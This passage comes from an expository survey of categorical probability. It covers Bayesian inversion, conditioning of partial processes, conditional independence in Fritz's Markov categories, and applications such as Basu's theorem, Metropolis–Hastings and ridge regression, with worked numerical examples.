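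The theorem takes evidence in the form of an effect, but evidence can also come as a probability distribution. Di Lavore and colleagues compare two rules, named after Judea Pearl and Richard Jeffrey. Pearl's rule pulls an effect back through a channel and updates the prior, as in backward inference. Jeffrey's rule takes a new distribution over the channel's outputs and sends it through the Bayesian inversion. The rules give different results for the earlier state ω = ⅓|a⟩ + ½|b⟩ + ⅙|c⟩ and the channel f that sends a to 0 or 1 with equal probability, b to 1 and c to 0, when the evidence is "fifty-fifty between 0 and 1". As an effect, this evidence has the value ½ on both outputs, which normalisation cancels, so Pearl's rule leaves ω unchanged. Jeffrey's rule gives ⅜|a⟩ + ⅜|b⟩ + ¼|c⟩, from which f outputs 0 with probability 7/16 instead of ⅓, closer to the reported ½. Pearl's rule suits an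 uninformative report, while Jeffrey's suits one that corrects the predicted distribution. The two rules agree when the evidence gives one output with certainty.

### Inversion from a likelihood

Statisticians usually specify a channel by a *likelihood*, a function ℓ(x, y) that gives the density of the output y for the input x. Cho and Jacobs treat ℓ as an effect on X ⊗ Y. It represents a channel c with respect to a measure ν on Y if

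c = (ℓ ⊗ id) ∘ (id ⊗ copy) ∘ (id ⊗ ν).

Here ν produces a value y, which is copied. One copy enters ℓ together with x, and the other is the output. In integral form, c(x)(B) = ∫_B ℓ(x, y) ν(dy). For real-valued outputs, ν is usually Lebesgue measure, which has infinite total mass, so the likelihood equation is another reason to leave the affine setting.

Given a prior σ on X, let m = ℓ ∘ (σ ⊗ id), so that m(y) = ∫_X ℓ(x, y) σ(dx). This is the overall density of y. An inversion of c should weight the prior by ℓ(x, y) and divide by m(y), but m(y) may be zero or infinite for some y. The paper therefore asks only that m be *almost invertible*, meaning that there is an effect q for which

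(m ⊗ q) ∘ copy

is almost equal to discard with respect to the output state c ∘ σ. In other words, m(y)q(y) = 1 except on a set of outputs with probability zero. The theorem says that weighting σ by ℓ(x, y) and multiplying by q(y) then gives a Bayesian inversion of c. To check the inversion equation, one has to cancel m against q while y is still correlated with x, and for this step the theorem assumes equality strengthening.

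For s-finite kernels, almost invertibility holds automatically. Let q(y) be 1/m(y) where m(y) is positive and finite, and 0 elsewhere. The outputs with m(y) = 0 have total probability ∫ m(y) ν(dy) = 0, where the integral runs over those outputs. Where m(y) is infinite, the same integral would be infinite unless ν gave those outputs weight zero, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The inversion is therefore

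d(y)(A) = ∫_A ℓ(x, y) σ(dx) / ∫_X ℓ(x, y) σ(dx)

for almost every y. Nothing here requires X or Y to be standard Borel, so a likelihood guarantees an inversion on spaces where the general existence theorem does not apply. It isn't a necessary condition, though. The identity channel on the real line is its own inversion, yet it has no likelihood, because ν would have to give positive weight to each of uncountably many points, which no s-finite measure can do.

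The formula also applies to data that are partly discrete and partly continuous. In a second version of the weather table, temperature and humidity are numbers, and Cho and Jacobs model each by a normal distribution. On days with play, the mean temperature is 73°F with standard deviation 6.2, and the mean humidity is 79.1% with standard deviation 10.2. On days without play, the mean temperature is 74.6°F with standard deviation 7.9, and the mean humidity is 86.2% with standard deviation 9.7. The day to classify is sunny and windy, with a temperature of 66°F and a humidity of 90%.

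| Feature | Given play | Given no play |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny (probability) | 2/9 | 3/5 |
| 66°F (density) | 0.0340 | 0.0279 |
| 90% humidity (density) | 0.0221 | 0.0381 |
| Windy (probability) | 3/9 | 3/5 |

Multiplying each column by its prior, 9/14 or 5/14, gives weights of about 3.580 × 10⁻⁵ for play and 13.674 × 10⁻⁵ for no play. Unlike probabilities, densities depend on the unit of measurement, but switching to Celsius would multiply both columns by the same factor, which normalisation removes. The paper reports a probability of play of 0.207, compared with 20.8% in the textbook by Witten and colleagues, and attributes the difference to rounding. This is plausible, since rounding the weights to 3.6 and 13.7 changes the answer to 0.208.

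One can invert a channel made of several steps by inverting each step separately. If f comes first and g second, inverting g for the state f ∘ σ and then f for σ gives an inversion of g ∘ f. St. Clere Smithe (2022), in *Compositional Active Inference I*, uses this rule and Cho and Jacobs's likelihood formula to describe layered statistical models. He suggests that the rule explains how parts of the brain such as the visual cortex can work as a stack of local circuits, each performing approximate inference.

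### Conditioning partial processes

*Partial Markov Categories* covers the disintegration of non-causal processes, which need not preserve total probability. Di Lavore and colleagues define a partial Markov category as a CD-category in which every process f: X → Y ⊗ Z has a conditional, meaning a process from X ⊗ Y to Z that recovers f when combined with the marginal of f on Y. The main discrete example uses *subdistributions*, whose weights sum to at most one; the missing weight is the probability of failure.

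Normalisation then no longer needs to be defined by division. When Y is I, the type with no wire, the marginal discard ∘ f gives the probability that f has any output, and the conditional n(f) gives the distribution of that output. By the definition of a conditional, running both on copies of the input rebuilds f. The updated state σ|ₚ becomes a Bayesian inversion of p, as the reviewer had observed.

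Normalising twice has the same effect as normalising once, and normalising f before composing it with g does not change the final normalised result, so n(g ∘ f) = n(g ∘ n(f)), up to almost equality. But n(g ∘ f) is not in general n(g) ∘ n(f). Let f be a fair choice between a and b, and let g send a to 0 with certainty and b to 1 with probability ½, failing otherwise. Then g ∘ f = ½|0⟩ + ¼|1⟩, which normalises to ⅔|0⟩ + ⅓|1⟩. Normalising g first gives ½|0⟩ + ½|1⟩ instead, because the normalised g sends b to 1 with certainty and so loses the information that b leads to failure half the time.

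Observing a value exactly requires a further process, the comparator. It takes two values, outputs the common value if they agree and fails if they differ. The warden's answer in the puzzle enters the diagram through a comparison with B. But for a continuous quantity, a comparison with any fixed value succeeds with probability zero, so the result cannot be normalised. Di Lavore and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a formal effect for each exact observation and a rule that lets the observed value replace the wire. They show that observing y through a channel is then the same, up to a scalar, as evaluating the channel's Bayesian inversion at y.

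### Normalisation boxes

Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025), in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, give two reasons for preferring partial processes when conditioning. First, a partial process can have no output on inputs of probability zero, instead of an arbitrary one. Second, updating is partial, because no update exists for evidence that the prior rules out.

In their diagrams, a shaded box drawn around part of a network normalises its contents for each input separately. To disintegrate a joint state, one compares one of its wires with a new input wire, discards the result of the comparison and draws a box around the whole. Earlier work had found several rules for such boxes. For instance, a channel applied last inside a box can move outside it, because it preserves total weight. What the paper adds is a rule for removing a box altogether. If a state ω gives every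 value positive probability, then

n(compare ∘ (ω ⊗ id)) = id.

The process inside compares a value drawn from ω with the input x. The only possible output is x, with weight ω(x), and normalisation rescales that weight to 1. A weight of zero can't be rescaled to 1, so the rule requires ω to have *full support*.

One of the paper's examples is a fault tree, a network of logic gates that engineers use to trace how component failures cause a system to fail. Components A, B, C and E fail independently with probabilities ½, ⅓, ¼ and ⅕, and the system fails if (A or B), (B or C) and E all hold. Suppose an engineer can observe whether "A or B" holds. How likely is a system failure if it does, and how likely if it doesn't?

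Jacobs and colleagues begin with a box around the network and move out everything that acts after the observation. The box still contains B, the gate "A or B" and the comparison with the observed value. They then replace the channel from B to the gate with its Bayesian inversion d, so that the gate's value comes first and B follows from it. If the gate's value is 1, d gives B = 1 with probability ⅓ / (⅓ + ⅔ · ½) = ½, and if it is 0, B must be 0. They move d out too, which leaves only a comparison with the state ⅔|1⟩ + ⅓|0⟩ in the box. The box then disappears because this state has full support.

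This leaves an ordinary channel from the observation to the system. If "A or B" holds, then "B or C" holds with probability ½ + ½ · ¼ = ⅝, and the system fails with probability ⅝ · ⅕ = ⅛. If "A or B" does not hold, the system cannot fail. One derivation thus covers both possible observations. The paper does the same for part of a medical network with six possible combinations of evidence, and six queries to a standard software library gave the same answers. All the paper's examples are discrete because one assumption about comparators fails for continuous variables.

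### Conditioning and intervention

The same tools apply to a causal question that conditioning alone can't answer. In Pearl's well-known example, a hidden genetic factor may influence both smoking and cancer, while smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs. In Jacobs and colleagues' illustrative data, about 68% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers have cancer. The question is how these rates would change if an experimenter decided who smokes, which would remove the genetic factor's influence on smoking.

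Jacobs and other colleagues had earlier answered this with *comb disintegration*, which splits the joint state of smoking, tar and cancer into the channel from smoking to tar and a "comb", a process with a gap in the middle. The comb first outputs whether someone smokes, then takes in whether there is tar, then outputs whether there is cancer. Feeding the tar channel a chosen value instead of the comb's first output gives the effect of the intervention. The method needs a larger category, in which wires can bend back from outputs to inputs.

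The 2025 paper gets the same figures without leaving the original category. Drawing the genetic factor is equivalent to drawing smoking status from its marginal and then running the inversion from smoking to genes. One can therefore choose a value for smoking, draw tar from it, draw a second, independent smoking status in place of the genes, and feed that status and the tar into the disintegration that predicts cancer. The average probability of cancer is 0.756 with tar and 0.228 without it. Smokers have tar with probability 0.595 and non-smokers with probability 0.048, so the cancer rates under the intervention are 54% with smoking and 25% without. In these data, smoking still roughly doubles the risk, but part of the observed difference came from the hidden genetic factor.

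The calculation needs the cancer rate for every combination of smoking and tar, including smokers without tar. If all smokers and nobody else had tar, smokers without tar would have probability zero, and the joint state would not determine their cancer rate. Full support would then fail, so the box around the disintegration could not be removed.

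## Conditional independence and Fritz's Markov categories

The smoking calculation assumed that the genetic factor affects tar in the lungs only through smoking. Tar and genes are then correlated, but someone who knows whether a person smokes learns nothing more about that person's genes from the tar. Probabilists call this conditional independence. For discrete variables, it means P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z) whenever P(z) is positive. Similarly, two flips of a coin of unknown bias are correlated but independent given the bias.

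### Independence as a factorisation

Cho and Jacobs state the definition for any affine CD-category that admits disintegration. Let ω be a joint state on X ⊗ Y ⊗ Z with marginal ω_Z on Z. Disintegrating its marginals gives channels f: Z → X, g: Z → Y and h: Z → X ⊗ Y. Then X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if

h = (f ⊗ g) ∘ copy, up to ω_Z-almost equality.

On the right-hand side, one copy of z goes into f and the other into g, so x and y have nothing in common except z. Cho and Jacobs prove that each of the following conditions is equivalent to this one:

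- P(x, y, z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z) · P(z). Draw z and make three copies; one goes straight out, and the other two pass through f and g.
- P(x | y, z) = P(x | z). The disintegration from Y ⊗ Z to X is almost equal to the process that discards y and applies f to z.
- P(x, y, z) = P(x | z) · P(y, z). Draw y and z together, and apply f to a copy of z.

They also derive four rules, known as the *semigraphoid* axioms, that people use to reason about independence in Bayesian networks:

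- Symmetry: if X ⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥ X | Z.
- Decomposition: if X ⊥ Y ⊗ Z | W, then X ⊥ Y | W and X ⊥ Z | W.
- Weak union: if X ⊥ Y ⊗ Z | W, then X ⊥ Y | Z ⊗ W.
- Contraction: if X ⊥ Z | W and X ⊥ Y | Z ⊗ W, then X ⊥ Y ⊗ Z | W.

Weak union is less obvious than it looks, because conditioning on another variable can make independent variables dependent. If X and Y are the results of two fair coin flips and Z records whether they agree, then X and Y are independent, but given Z, each determines the other. Weak union doesn't apply here because it assumes that X is independent of the pair (Y, Z).

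Contraction has a short proof.

1. Since X ⊥ Y | Z ⊗ W, we can produce ω by drawing y, z and w from their marginal and sending copies of z and w through the disintegration k: Z ⊗ W → X.
2. Since X ⊥ Z | W, the channel k is almost equal to a process that discards z and sends w through a channel m: W → X.
3. Replace k by that process. The copy of z that used to enter k now ends in a discarder, so the copying laws remove it.
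4. What remains draws y, z and w together and produces x from w alone. By the last of the equivalent conditions, X ⊥ Y ⊗ Z | W.

### Equality strengthening

The definition of almost equality is not enough to justify the replacement in step 3. It lets us replace k with another process when the rest of the diagram keeps only copies of z and w, but here the diagram also keeps y, which is correlated with both.

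Cho and Jacobs therefore call two channels c and d from X to Y *strongly* σ-almost equal if

(c ⊗ id) ∘ ω = (d ⊗ id) ∘ ω

for every joint state ω on X ⊗ Z, with any Z, whose first marginal is σ. The extra wire can carry anything correlated with the input. A category admits *equality strengthening* if almost equal channels are always strongly almost equal. Cho and Jacobs rely on this property when they compose disintegrations, and again in their theorem on likelihoods.

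The property follows by disintegrating ω into σ and a channel e: X → Z, which gives (c ⊗ id) ∘ ω = (c ⊗ e) ∘ copy ∘ σ. The extra value now comes from a copy of x, so the definition of almost equality allows us to replace c with d.

General measurable spaces need a different argument, since disintegrations may not exist there. For a fixed set B, the difference |c(x)(B) − d(x)(B)| is zero for σ-almost every x, so its integral remains zero when restricted to cases where z lies in some set C. Equality strengthening therefore holds for all measurable spaces.

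### What Fritz kept and what he changed

In *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels, conditional independence* (2019; journal version 2020), Fritz adopted the axioms for affine CD-categories under the name Markov categories. He credits the definition of disintegration to Peter Golubtsov, who published it in 2002, and says Cho and Jacobs rediscovered it. Golubtsov had already proved a form of Bayes' theorem for one category in 1994.

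Fritz's term for a disintegration is a conditional, and he allows the joint state to depend on an input. A conditional of a process f: A → X ⊗ Y is a channel f′: X ⊗ A → Y with

f(x, y | a) = f′(y | x, a) · f(x | a).

One copy of a produces x, and the other goes into f′ together with a copy of x. The extra input makes it possible to condition in stages. Conditioning a joint state of X, Y and Z on X leaves a channel from X to Y ⊗ Z, and conditioning that channel on Y requires a definition that applies to channels as well as states. With finite sets, one divides for each a separately. With standard Borel spaces, the conditional must also vary measurably with a, and Fritz relies on a proof by Vladimir Bogachev and Ilya Malofeev that it can.

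Fritz had hoped to treat conditioning as an operation with its own laws, but he gave this up, partly because conditionals are not unique. His argument with two copies of an input showed that requiring uniqueness would make the theory trivial. For example, a coin could then have only one state, so "certainly heads" and "certainly tails" would be the same distribution.

His definition of conditional independence does not assume that conditionals exist. A state ψ on X ⊗ W ⊗ Y satisfies X ⊥ Y | W if there are some state φ on W and some channels f: W → X and g: W → Y such that

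ψ = (f ⊗ id ⊗ g) ∘ copy₃ ∘ φ,

where copy₃ makes three copies. Discarding wires then shows that φ is the marginal on W and that f and g are conditionals. Other states in the same category may have none. Symmetry, decomposition and contraction hold in every Markov category under this definition. Contraction no longer needs equality strengthening, because the definition supplies a channel that produces y from copies of z and w. Only weak union needs conditionals. If a channel produces x₁ and x₂ together from w, one has to split it into a channel for x₂ and a conditional for x₁ given x₂ and w, which is where the extra input comes in.

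It is still unclear how either account relates to the work of Alex Simpson, who in 2018 proposed axioms that any reasonable notion of conditional independence should satisfy, but did not define a specific notion. Cho and Jacobs left the comparison to future work, and Fritz had not made it in detail either.

### Causality and composition up to almost equality

Fritz has an axiom he calls *causality* in place of equality strengthening. It concerns processes f: A → W and g: W → X, followed by either h₁ or h₂ from X to Y, with outputs w, x and y. The axiom requires that if the choice between h₁ and h₂ makes no difference to the joint distribution of x and y, for any input, then it also makes no difference to the joint distribution of w, x and y. So if the choice at the last step does not change how y correlates with x, it cannot change how y correlates with anything earlier.

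Fritz, Gonda and colleagues (2023), in *Dilations and Information Flow Axioms in Categorical Probability*, prove that causality is equivalent to equality strengthening with an extra input. A *dilation* of a process p: A → X is a process from A to X ⊗ E that becomes p when one discards E. Equality strengthening with an input means that channels that are almost equal with respect to p remain interchangeable when any dilation of p replaces p. To derive equality strengthening from causality, let f be the dilation and g the process that discards E. For the converse, let E hold the earlier value w and a copy of x. Every Markov category with conditionals is causal. The category of all measurable spaces is also causal, although it lacks some conditionals.

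Causality matters when we treat almost equal channels as the same. Consider a category whose objects are types with a chosen state, and whose arrows from (X, σ) to (Y, τ) are channels c with c ∘ σ = τ, up to σ-almost equality. Composition must not depend on the choice of representatives. Replacing the first of two channels by an almost equal one causes no problem, because the second channel acts on the output in the same way. Replacing the second channel, g, by an almost equal g′ preserves the joint distribution of its input y and output z. But for the composites to be almost equal, the joint distribution of z and x, the input to the first channel, must also stay the same. Causality guarantees that it does.

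If conditionals exist, every arrow c from (X, σ) to (Y, τ) has a Bayesian inversion c† from (Y, τ) to (X, σ), and it is unique in this category. Fritz observes that inversion is then a *dagger functor*, meaning that

(d ∘ c)† = c† ∘ d†, c†† = c and id† = id.

The dagger also respects parallel composition, so (c ⊗ d)† = c† ⊗ d†. The proof is easy if one represents each arrow by its coupling, because inversion then just swaps the two wires. Clerc and colleagues had found the dagger for standard Borel spaces, and Fritz's version solves a problem they had left open.

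### A test with negative probabilities

Copying and discarding still obey their laws if probabilities can be negative, as long as they sum to one. Such "signed" tables form a Markov category, but much of the theory fails there. Take the joint state

ψ = |00⟩ − |01⟩ + |10⟩.

The first marginal ψ₁ gives 0 the weight 1 − 1 = 0 and gives 1 the weight 1. A disintegration c would have to satisfy ψ(0, 0) = c(0)(0) · ψ₁(0), but the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. So ψ has no disintegration from the first wire to the second. This cannot happen with ordinary probabilities, because they are nonnegative, so if a marginal is zero, every entry in its sum is zero.

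In the same example, composition does not preserve almost equality. The second marginal is σ = 2|0⟩ − |1⟩, and ψ does have a disintegration in the other direction, the channel f that sends 0 to ½|0⟩ + ½|1⟩ and 1 to 0. The state f ∘ σ has weight zero at 0 and weight one at 1. Let c send 0 to a and 1 to b, and let d send both to b. These channels differ only at 0, so they are almost equal for f ∘ σ. But on input 0, which has weight 2 in σ, c ∘ f gives ½|a⟩ + ½|b⟩ and d ∘ f gives b, so the composites are not almost equal for σ and causality fails.

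A third property, positivity, also fails. Fritz calls a Markov category *positive* if, whenever a process f followed by a process g gives a deterministic result, that result is independent of f's output, given the input. Fritz and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the simpler condition that a deterministic output is independent of every other output. They use a joint state of the same form as ψ to show how negative weights violate this condition. The first wire of ψ is certainly 1, but the product of ψ's marginals is 2|10⟩ − |11⟩, which is not ψ. Fritz and colleagues also prove that causality implies positivity and that the converse is false.

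Positivity can fail without negative numbers. In *quasi-Borel spaces*, which computer scientists use for programs that handle random functions, one can draw a real number x from a normal distribution and form the random set {x}. Any number chosen in advance has probability zero of lying in this set, and {x} has the same distribution there as the empty set. The set on its own is therefore deterministic. But x always belongs to it, so x and the set are not independent. Fritz and colleagues connect this with privacy, since someone who does not already have x cannot learn its value from the set.

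### Theorems from the axioms

Basu's theorem, a classical result in statistics, has a proof of a few lines in this framework. A statistical model is a channel p from parameters Θ to samples X, and a statistic is a deterministic channel on X. Fritz's version needs these definitions:

- A statistic s: X → V is *sufficient* if a single channel r: V → X recovers the conditional distribution of the sample from s, whatever the parameter.
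- A statistic a is *ancillary* if the distribution of a ∘ p does not depend on the parameter, so that a ∘ p = ψ ∘ discard for some state ψ.
- A channel q is *complete* if u ∘ q = v ∘ q always implies that u and v are almost equal with respect to q.

The theorem states that if s is sufficient, s ∘ p is complete and a is ancillary, then s and a are independent for each parameter. By sufficiency, r ∘ s ∘ p = p, and hence

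a ∘ r ∘ s ∘ p = a ∘ p = ψ ∘ discard = ψ ∘ discard ∘ s ∘ p.

Completeness implies that a ∘ r is almost equal to ψ ∘ discard. By sufficiency, we can get the joint distribution of the two statistics by drawing the value of s, copying it and sending one copy through r and then a. Replacing a ∘ r with ψ ∘ discard throws that copy away and draws the value of a from ψ, independently of s.

For example, take several draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1. The sample mean is sufficient and complete, and the sample variance is ancillary, so the two are independent by Basu's theorem. This avoids the density calculation in the usual direct proof, but one still has to show completeness, which is an analytic fact about normal distributions.

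Fritz, Gonda and Paolo Perrone later gave a categorical proof of de Finetti's theorem, which concerns infinite random sequences whose distribution does not change when one reorders finitely many terms, such as repeated flips of a coin of unknown bias. According to the theorem, every such sequence of values in a standard Borel space arises by drawing a distribution at random, copying it and sampling from each copy independently.

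The *d-separation* criterion, which is used to find conditional independences from the graph of a Bayesian network, also has a categorical proof. A simpler criterion is to remove the wires of the variables one conditions on and check whether the diagram becomes disconnected. Robert Spekkens pointed out the idea behind it to Fritz. In the factorisation of ψ above, removing W disconnects X from Y.

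These theorems were known before. In *Absolute continuity, supports and idempotent splitting in categorical probability*, Fritz, Gonda and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about ordinary probability that they believe to be new. A channel is *idempotent* if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. For example, the channel that replaces a die roll with a random roll of the same parity is idempotent. This channel also *splits*, meaning that it factors through a smaller type. One channel reduces the roll to "even" or "odd", and a second draws a random roll of that parity. The paper proves that every idempotent channel on a standard Borel space splits through another standard Borel space. This strengthens a result of David Blackwell, and Fritz and colleagues know of no proof by measure theory alone. Their proof still uses measure theory to check that standard Borel spaces satisfy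 the categorical conditions.

### Recent uses

Comfort and Lemay (2025), in *From Moore-Penrose to Markov via Gauss*, date the growth of the field to the late 2010s and call Cho and Jacobs's article a "landmark paper". They study Gaussian variables, where conditioning Y on X involves dividing by the variance of X, or multiplying by the inverse of its covariance matrix if X has several components. That matrix may have no inverse, but it always has a *Moore–Penrose inverse*, a unique substitute that Fritz had already used for this purpose. If X is constant, its variance is 0 and the substitute for 1/0 is 0, so the conditional does not depend on the value x of X. Other conditionals may vary with x at values that never occur. Comfort and Lemay describe all the possible conditionals and extend the construction to complex and quaternionic matrices.

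Categorical probability has also received funding from the Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder. The programme's stated aim is to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. Cho and Jacobs's paper predates the agency and is about probability, not AI safety.

Cornish and Wang (2026), in *A categorical account of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, apply the theory to a standard method for sampling from a complicated distribution μ. The algorithm proposes a move from the current point to another, accepts it with some probability and otherwise stays put. It is *reversible* if its channel P is its own Bayesian inversion for μ:

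(id ⊗ P) ∘ copy ∘ μ = (P ⊗ id) ∘ copy ∘ μ.

Discarding the first wire gives P ∘ μ = μ, so a chain that starts in μ stays in μ. Suppose that μ = ⅔|a⟩ + ⅓|b⟩ and that the algorithm always proposes the other point. If it accepts every move from b to a and half of those from a to b, both moves have probability ⅓, and P is reversible.

Markov categories suffice for these definitions. The accepted moves alone do not have total probability one, so Cornish and Wang analyse them in a CD-category. To combine acceptance with rejection, they need a further operation that adds processes. Using it, they prove that a condition on the acceptance probabilities is necessary and sufficient for reversibility. The earlier measure-theoretic theorem they started from established only sufficiency.

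In *Statistical models as natural transformations* (2026), Vaccarino treats ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large coefficients, as a Bayesian inversion. The channel is the linear model with Gaussian noise of variance σ₀², the prior on the coefficients is Gaussian with variance τ², and the mean of the inverted channel is the ridge estimate with penalty σ₀²/τ². Statisticians have long known this interpretation. Vaccarino adds an analysis of how the prior behaves when the experimental design changes. The prior stays consistent when some of the observed conditions are dropped, but the only linear changes of the explanatory variables that leave it unchanged are those that preserve lengths and angles. Rescaling a single variable therefore changes the estimate, which is why textbooks advise standardising the variables first.
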